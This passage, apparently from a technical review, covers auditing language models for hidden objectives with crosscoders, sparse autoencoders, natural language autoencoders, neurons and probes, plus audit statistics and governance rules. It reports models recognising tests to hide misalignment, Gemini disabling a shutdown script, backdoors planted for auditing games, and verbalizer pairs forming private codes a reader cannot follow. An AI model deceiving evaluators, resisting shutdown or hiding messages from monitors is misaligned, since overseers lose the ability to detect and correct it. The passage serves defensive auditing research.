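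A crosscoder avoids relying on a dictionary made for only one of the models. In the design that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes, the encoder reads both models' activations together, and each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}[\mathbf{x}^{\text{old}};\, \mathbf{x}^{\text{new}}] + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}\right)$$

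To find what fine-tuning added, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{new}}\| - \|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{old}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{new}}\|,\, \|\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{old}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 1 means only the new model uses the latent, 0 means only the old model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

The sparsity penalty can make this measure wrong, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains. Suppose a property contributes a component of length 5 to the new model's activations and 0.4 to the old model's, and its latent activates at 1. If the penalty equals the length $d$ of each decoder direction, training minimises $(5-d)^2 + d$ for the new model and $(0.4-d)^2 + d$ for the old one. The best lengths are 4.5 and 0, so $\Delta_i$ is 1 and the property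 looks entirely new, although the old model had it too. The paper proposes the BatchTopK design, which has no such penalty.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours shared latents over exclusive ones, because a shared latent reduces the error for both models. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. An auditor who finds no exclusive latents therefore has little reason to conclude that fine-tuning added nothing. A simpler design trains an SAE on the difference $\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{old}}$, so it uses no latents for activity that is the same in both models.

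Wu and Che compared a new model with four others. They kept their shared dictionary fixed, fitted a decoder for the new model, and trained a second dictionary on what the first failed to reconstruct. To test this, they planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, including promoting an invented dessert brand and defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. In all six runs, the top latent in the second dictionary matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

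This comparison shows an advantage, but the search relied on transcripts already known to contain the planted objective. Wu and Che ranked the latents by how differently each one responded to those transcripts and to control transcripts. An auditor with the same transcripts would also have found the objective by reading the ordinary SAE's top 12 latents.

Their study of the unmodified Qwen model was closer to a real search, because they chose politics as a topic without knowing what they would find. The second dictionary contained a group of latents about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. On their test prompts, suppressing this group lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. It left 100 answers about subjects such as maths and recipes essentially unchanged.

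The result of any such comparison depends on what the auditor compares the model with. Training can leave side effects that an auditor might mistake for the hidden behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), two models showed their implanted behaviour equally often, but one of them also repeated itself in ordinary conversations. An auditor can also miss a behaviour because the reference models share it, and this error is harder to notice. If all four of Wu and Che's reference models flattered their users, the shared dictionary could represent flattery too, and flattery would not stand out as unusual in the fifth model.

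## What laboratories use instead, and whether it avoids the problem

Two laboratories behind much of the research on dictionaries have since moved their main effort elsewhere. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a broader change of direction in December 2026. Several of the methods they turned to don't need a dictionary. An auditor who adopts one still has to ask whether another auditor using it on the same model would get the same result.

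### Why the priorities changed

By March 2025, the DeepMind team no longer believed that SAE latents were canonical. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were far from capturing a true set of concepts, and they weren't sure that such a set exists. They thought SAEs could still be useful, because an imperfect tool can help people debug a failure or recognise deception. They ran the test on harmful intent to see whether SAEs were already useful. The result was negative, and other groups' poor results in steering and in unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) reinforced it. The few clear successes were mostly in contrived settings. The team moved on to topics such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning, but kept using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets.

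That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) turned this experience into a general policy for the team. They now start from a safety problem, define an objective test of progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. In hindsight, they thought they had spent too much of 2024 lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity, since nobody knew what a smaller error would let an auditor do.

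Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and added a sentence giving shutdown priority. Gemini then always complied, and the team had not needed to examine its activations.

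Anthropic changed its priorities for different reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms by decomposing it into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, following a series of incidents that included cyber exploits against real systems.

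These reasons would apply even if every dictionary were canonical. If anything, they make reading activations by some method more urgent, so they are weak evidence against SAEs. DeepMind's decision is stronger evidence because it followed direct comparisons.

Anthropic was still using dictionaries in 2026. The Mythos Preview audit in April, described earlier, relied on SAE latents. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) published work on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a new variant called the turn-averaged SAE in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*. All of this predates the December announcement, so it doesn't show how much dictionary work will continue.

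### Turning activations into text

An SAE gives an auditor a list of active latents, which someone then has to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the need for such interpretation as a shortcoming of existing tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with a description in English. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has two parts, both made from copies of the model under audit:

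1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description of it in a few short fragments.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.

If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x}))\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

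This loss doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions stay the same, so the loss does too, but every description that uses either word is now false. Similarly, the rotated dictionary had the same loss as the original.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that two other parts of the training discourage such swaps. Before the joint training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from those summaries. Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning therefore depends on these choices, and a team that used different summaries or a weaker penalty could get different descriptions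 from the same activations.

### What the descriptions have found

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have contributed to audits. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that, during the training of Opus 4.8, researchers found the model apparently reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that, on an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs outperformed the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data.

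The most convincing case is one that an auditor could check without an NLA. The NLA's descriptions suggested that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. Šekrst and Geld recount how the researchers followed this lead and confirmed it by finding faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

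The finding about tests is harder to confirm. Making prompts more realistic changed the descriptions as expected, and so did steering. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The auditor has the same difficulty with a latent labelled "evaluation awareness".

NLAs can also reveal information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor testing a stronger model would need to find other kinds of unreported knowledge.

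An existing NLA may also work on a fine-tuned model. This would help in audits like AuditBench, where the SAE tool used a dictionary made for the original Llama. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original models' activations from theirs, and gave the NLAs the difference. The NLAs' descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

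### How two NLAs can disagree

Bazzani and Mossing trained four versions of the NLA method, with three seeds each, and their results suggest that the seed still matters. In the test closest to an audit for deception, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool. They kept the cases where Qwen invented an answer without saying so, then checked whether the NLAs' descriptions mentioned this. Scores varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions. Two auditors with separately trained NLAs could therefore disagree about whether Qwen represented its answer as invented.

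Training an NLA for longer can also make its descriptions less informative. Every score improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions got worse at mentioning the mathematical techniques behind Qwen's answers and at revealing a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training drops information that does little for reconstruction. They also note that an NLA could get a good score by repeating the text that produced the activation. Like the SAE with one latent for every data point, such an NLA could have a lower error but be less useful.

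A standard NLA is also incomplete. NLAs for three Claude models each read a single layer and explained about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. For six models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the word more often from an earlier layer than from the one they had trained the NLA on. Their improved version reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. It did better on most tests, but not at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

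They also reduced false statements by rewarding claims that a judge could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, offers a measure that helps to explain this:

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which claim $c$ is true. "The model is processing text" is true of all of them, so its informativeness is 0, while a claim true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9. A reward for truth alone favours less informative claims, so Bazzani and Mossing added the reward only for the last 50 steps.

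An activation has many true descriptions, so an NLA's description can't be the only correct one. Differences in wording are harmless, but an auditor needs the description to rule out false accounts, and Denamganaï found little sign that it does. Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a published NLA to test which of two accounts fitted an activation better. The NLA's account fitted better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it fitted better than a rival that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time. That is about one and a half standard errors above chance, with a standard error of 6.7 points. People would probably do no better, because they never see the real activation, whereas the test could compare the reconstructor's output with it.

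The false claims in this test were about the conversation itself, so a reader could check them against the transcript. The test didn't cover claims about what a model intends, which auditors most need to check.

Denamganaï also looked for private codes, such as the swapped words above. When another language model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstructions barely changed, so this NLA apparently used words in their usual senses. But in an artificial setting with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently developed private codes. An auditor should therefore repeat the rewording test on each new NLA.

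NLA descriptions aren't atomic either. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that caused it. An auditor can still intervene by editing the description:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,[R(d') - R(d)]$$

where $d$ is the original text, $d'$ is the edited text and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a model about to write a rhyming line, and steering with the difference made the line end in "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the description contained something the model used to choose its rhyme, though it says nothing about the other claims in the text.

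### Going back to neurons

Neurons avoid the seed problem most directly, because they are part of the network. Every auditor of a model gets the same ones without training anything. The neurons in question belong to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Each adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by its own activation:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{after}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{before}} + \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

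Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its vector. The sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it has no reconstruction error. An auditor also cannot rotate the neurons as freely as the latents in the plane example. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would generally change what the network computes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons without labelled examples, based on which passages activated each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

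Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. This helped an auditor find implanted behaviours, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). The comparison requires access to both models, but it avoids the problem of a dictionary made for only one of them. Using the same method, they also found evidence that most of the unlearning techniques they tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

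The case that neurons are readable comes mainly from the company Goodfire. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which an auditor could count as one job or two.

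The argument about atomic units also applies to neurons, though less strongly. Cammarata trained an image model at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. This looks much like feature splitting, but the network's size is a property of the model being audited, while the auditor chooses the dictionary's width.

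*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from a description could also make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens.

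These results are good evidence that strong activations are readable, but weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour. Suppose the weak activations are essential to a deception that affects one token in 10,000, and removing them triples the loss on that token. The average loss would rise by only about 0.02%, so the researchers wouldn't notice. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a neuron for news about fraud would pass the test with the label "deception", just as a latent would. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

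It isn't known whether the results carry over to the models that laboratories most need to audit. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Laboratories are interested in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

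Neurons are therefore unique for a given model, but a list of MLP neurons is incomplete because it omits the attention heads, which produced the withheld answers in Anthropic's study of refusals. A model can also spread a fact or a behaviour over many neurons, so an auditor still has to choose a group to examine, and two auditors with the same neurons can choose different groups.

Their tools for reading the neurons can also differ. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a direction contributes to the model's output by averaging its effects over many texts. In *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved this lens by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The change revealed more of the intermediate steps in models' reasoning, so an auditor's readings depend on which version they use.

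### Why probes suit monitoring

A linear probe needs the least compute of these methods, which matters when a laboratory wants to check every token a model reads or writes. The estimates below assume a model with 9 billion parameters and 4,000-entry activation vectors.

| What the auditor runs on one token | Approximate multiplications |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,000 |
| SAE encoder with 131,072 latents | 0.5 billion |
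| The model itself | 9 billion |
| NLA verbalizer writing 100 tokens | 900 billion |

A laboratory could run thousands of probes with less compute than one SAE encoder requires. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well probes worked and expected them to have many practical uses in monitoring frontier models with little compute. Describing every token, by contrast, would take about a hundred times as much compute as running the model.

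Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation NLAs require by averaging activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. Wider windows made it easier to detect an invented answer, until the window was longer than the invented passage. Wider windows also made it harder to recover a secret word, which was most visible at one point in the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know how many tokens the evidence spans can't choose the right window in advance.

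Probes also avoid the dictionary's dependence on the random seed, though two laboratories that label "deception" differently will build monitors that detect different things. A probe covers only one named property, and its direction can mix several simpler features, but neither limitation matters much for monitoring if the laboratory knows what it wants to detect.

### The case for better dictionaries

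The best argument for continuing with dictionaries is that nobody knows which of their faults are permanent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as encouraging evidence that a fairly small change can make real progress on a known fault. Researchers can also aim for the conditions under which SAEs have been proved to agree, although no one has yet met those conditions on a real language model.

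SAEs also have some advantages over the alternatives. Unlike an NLA, an SAE gives the same numbers each time an auditor runs it on the same activations, and the auditor can suppress one latent to test its effect. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovery, where probes are little help, and they remain keen on SAE research that uses auditing games.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and criticises the practice of judging interpretability against simpler methods on specific tasks, arguing that the research that survives will be whatever beats the benchmark, even if it adds little understanding. This is a fair reason to fund some research with no immediate use, but an auditor has to reach a conclusion about a model now and needs evidence that the chosen tool works. An auditing game can supply that evidence while still testing understanding, because the searchers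 win only if they work out the model's objective.

Improving dictionaries will also require better measures of their quality. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual interpretability score gives each latent equal weight, however often it fires. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, of which 990 are readable and the other ten account for half of all firings. The usual score would be 99%, but an auditor reading a transcript would understand only half of the firings.

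Smith and colleagues also suggest looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, even at some loss of quality. This could help an auditor more than a small gain in accuracy would, because retraining with several seeds would become practical.

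## Stating what the audit found

Dictionaries trained on the same model can differ, so auditors have to state how much each result should change readers' minds, including results from dictionaries where the audit found nothing.

### When the search finds nothing

Take an invented example. An auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The dictionary search raises an alarm for 30% of models that have one (the catch rate) and for 5% of models that don't (the false-alarm rate). Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden behaviour and 900 don't. The search comes back clean for 70 of the first group and 855 of the second, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden behaviour is

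$$\frac{70}{70 + 855} \approx 7.6\%$$

The clean result lowered the chance by only 2.4 percentage points. With the same false-alarm rate, a single search would need a catch rate of about 91% to bring the chance down to 1%.

Using more dictionaries helps if they miss hidden behaviours independently. The probability of five clean results is then $0.7^5$, or 17%, for a model with a hidden behaviour and $0.95^5$, or 77%, for a model without one. Five clean results would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour to about 2.4%. If all five dictionaries lack the concept for the same reason, the last four results add almost nothing, and the chance stays near 7.6%, the same as after one clean result.

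Real dictionaries are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that half of hidden behaviours are invisible to every dictionary the auditor could train, so a search raises an alarm on them only 5% of the time, by accident. The search catches the other half 55% of the time, which keeps the average at 30%. Five clean results now lower the chance of a hidden behaviour to 5.4%, and adding more dictionaries cannot bring it below 5.3%.

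| How the five dictionaries miss | Chance of a hidden behaviour after five clean results |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.4% |
| Half of all hidden behaviours are invisible to all five | 5.4% |
| All five always give the same result | 7.6% |

Retraining with new seeds protects only against misses that depend on the seed. Five dictionaries trained on the same web text have the same gaps in their data, and five searches with the same prompts all fail if those prompts never trigger the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists four possible reasons for a failed search: the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and the encoder. An auditor who trains five dictionaries should therefore vary more than the seed. Asking the model about its objectives is a useful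 extra check, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that a model's reports about itself can't rule out deceptive reasoning either.

A negative finding could read: "We used 2,000 prompts to search five layer 20 dictionaries trained on two kinds of text. No latent predicted concealment on held-out examples. The same search found 6 of 20 planted behaviours." This search would not support the much stronger claim that the model does not conceal its mistakes.

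### When a latent fires

With the same invented rates, the search raises an alarm for 30 of the 100 models with a hidden behaviour and for 45 of the 900 without one. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10% to 40%. This is a much bigger change than a clean result produces, but an alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

The results from the other dictionaries also affect the chance that an alarm is correct. If one of five independent dictionaries raises an alarm and the other four don't, that chance is only about 16%. An auditor who reported the alarm but left out the four clean results would lead readers to believe it was 40%.

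The 5% false-alarm rate also has to cover the whole search, which usually tests many latents. Suppose an auditor tests 100 candidates, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing by accident. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If the auditor tests 100 candidates in each of five dictionaries, and all the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%. An auditor who keeps training dictionaries until one contains a "deception" latent will almost certainly find one.

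The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 100 latents, an auditor tests each latent at a threshold of 0.05%. This works even when the latents are correlated, but it makes real signals easier to miss.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted latents that are false. It starts from each latent's p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the latent had nothing to do with the behaviour. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

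$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first $k$ latents. Suppose $m = 100$, the target $q$ is 10%, and the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0060. The limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the first three latents pass, provided no later p-value falls below its own limit. Bonferroni at 5% would accept only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an auditor who is drawing up a shortlist, and Bonferroni suits one who wants to name a single latent as evidence of misconduct.

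*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to control the false discovery rate. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. A classifier receives both, and a latent passes if its weight is sufficiently larger than its copy's. On film reviews and a dictionary for Pythia-70M, 129 of 512 latents passed at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal about sentiment, but failing the test doesn't prove that. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, so it would exclude a latent for a rare form of deception.

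Held-out confirmation, which means choosing latents on one set of examples and testing them once on another, is easier to carry out. If an irrelevant latent has a 1% chance of passing each stage, it has a 0.01% chance of passing both, and the chance that any of 100 such latents passes both is about 1%. A real latent also has to pass twice, so one that passes each stage 80% of the time passes both 64% of the time.

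Held-out data doesn't protect against a fault that both sets share. If the deceptive transcripts all end without a full stop, a punctuation latent will pass both stages. Success on held-out data also doesn't show that the model learned anything relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because nobody had corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

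Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. Other effects are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends comparing the result with randomised copies of the model, as Heap and colleagues did for auto-labels. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 21, which is below 0.05. Shuffling the labels takes less compute but only tests whether the latent is related to the label at all.

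### Estimating the catch rate with planted behaviours

The 30% catch rate was invented, but an auditor can estimate a real one. Another team plants behaviours in some copies of the model, and the auditor searches all the copies without knowing what, if anything, was planted in each. The catch rate is the share of planted behaviours the auditor finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of copies with nothing planted in which the auditor reports one.

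Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the auditor finds 6 of 20 planted behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 12% to 54%. Across that range, a clean result in the earlier example would leave a 5.1% to 9.3% chance that the model has the behaviour. One alarm among 20 unaltered copies is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 25%.

Even a precise estimate may not apply to behaviours that nobody planted. Researchers can plant only what they have thought of, and planting leaves its own traces. In AuditBench, auditing success depended on how the behaviour had been trained in. Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that the original benchmark's detectors already had this weakness, particularly for lies that the transcript alone doesn't reveal. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares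 probes trained on lies researchers requested with probes trained on lies models told unprompted. It cites evidence that models represent some types of deception differently, while their representations of other types overlap heavily.

*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results: a probe trained on one way of lying in one model family could detect a different way of lying in another, and probes also transferred between languages. The transfer between languages persisted when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, but the transfer between model families was less robust. The researchers prompted the models to lie, so the results don't show that a detector will transfer to lies a model tells without being prompted to lie.

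It is therefore safest to assume that a catch rate measured on planted behaviours is too high for natural ones. If the rate for natural behaviours were 10% instead of 30%, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has such a behaviour only from 10% to 9.5%. The auditor can reduce this bias by tuning the tool on some kinds of behaviour and measuring the catch rate on others, planted by a different method. A laboratory can also keep old versions of its models in which staff found real misbehaviour by other means, and give them to auditors unannounced. That test would still not cover kinds of behaviour that nobody has found.

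### What the report should disclose

A reader can judge whether a finding depends on the dictionary only if the report describes how the auditor made and used it.

| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Layer, width and L0 | They affect whether a concept gets one latent, several or none |
| The dictionary's training data | A dictionary trained on general text, or on the model before fine-tuning, may lack the relevant latents |
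| Seeds and recurrence rate | A count such as "three of four runs" shows how likely a second auditor is to find the latent again |
| How the latents were chosen | The number of latents, dictionaries and thresholds tried determines the risk of a false alarm |
| Probe baseline | A linear probe with the same examples and layer shows whether the dictionary added anything |
| Steering results | Failed attempts and random directions show whether the effect is specific to the latent |
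| Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Without them, a clean result has no definite meaning |

The report should also state how many known cases of the behaviour the latent fired on. Bal found that a latent can closely match a feature's direction without firing on that feature. This mismatch was much worse in a poorly trained SAE, where 22 features had a closely matching latent but 17 of them never made it fire, even at cosine similarities of up to 0.9998. In a GPT-2 dictionary, a handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

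The report must also separate the evidence for choosing a latent from the evidence about its effects, since the two can differ, as in the Kobe Bryant example. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used linear probes on four models to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. The probes were right in 17% to 35% of cases. Some of the errors occurred because the probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents that fire elsewhere. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, were right in 91% to 97% of cases. An auditor with access to the weights can compute these gradients with one backward pass per prompt.

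For steering, the report should say what happened to the SAE's reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the error in place:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector of original latent activations and $\mathbf{f}'$ is the edited vector. If the auditor instead replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with the edited reconstruction, the model also loses the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the dictionary did not reconstruct, and that loss could cause the change in behaviour.

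Disclosure isn't enough if a report's conclusions don't depend on the evidence it cites. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) gave a small language model evidence from inside another model and had it write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In a control condition, the evidence belonged to a different passage. Reviewers judged that 39 of these 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writing model cited 96% of the available SAE labels when they were irrelevant and 93% when they belonged to the right passage.

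The writer could read each passage directly, so it didn't need the labels to be right. An auditor with access to a model's transcripts is in a similar position. The auditor could easily copy Yoo's control by swapping in latents from another model's audit and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the auditor should report that the finding rests on the transcripts.

### What governance documents ask for

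The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), model evaluations include a range of methods, and developers should generally use at least the state of the art. Developers who sign must also test models in ways that minimise deception during the evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Before release, they must submit a report covering risk analysis, the model's behaviour and external evaluations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

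Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such rules depend on knowledge that current tests can't provide. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and they classify the Code's accepted evidence as behavioural.

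Their argument about testing is sound, but the law less clearly demands proof of absence. For SB-53, California's frontier AI transparency law, they infer this demand from what would make a developer's transparency report meaningful, and they accept that a developer can comply without such proof. They also acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to require a careful process because nobody can verify the outcome.

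In a proposed voluntary pilot, a developer makes a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe has to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95. Removing the components that supposedly cause the refusals has to lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Comparing the model before and after safety training has to show that the mechanism emerged during that training. An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment and publishes the result even if the claim fails.

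SAEs aren't among the three kinds of evidence, though the verifier could apply the same tests to a latent. The pilot's rules should then require new seeds. The verifier follows the developer's published code, and if that code fixes the seed, it should produce nearly the same dictionary again. This would confirm the calculation but wouldn't show whether another dictionary gives the same answer.

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. They consider the most serious to be that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence. They reply that three independent lines of evidence are harder to get wrong than one, and that governments should demand less if the pilot fails. The reply is reasonable to the extent that the lines are independent. If all three rely on the same labelled prompts, a flaw in the prompts could make all three wrong, just as five dictionaries can miss a behaviour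 for the same reason.

Another objection is that better behavioural tests, combined into a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), would be enough, as they are in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that testers can check directly, such as limits on a narrow capability. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. But their pilot project covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a test set. "The model has no hidden objective" isn't such a claim, so the project wouldn't close the gap that motivates it.

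Safety cases can still use a dictionary audit as partial evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness as criteria for evidence. A dictionary trained with only one seed is weak on reproducibility, and one trained before the model was fine-tuned is weak on recency. Coverage is the hardest to show, since nobody has a full list of the concepts the dictionary should contain.

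### If the model has no single unit for deception

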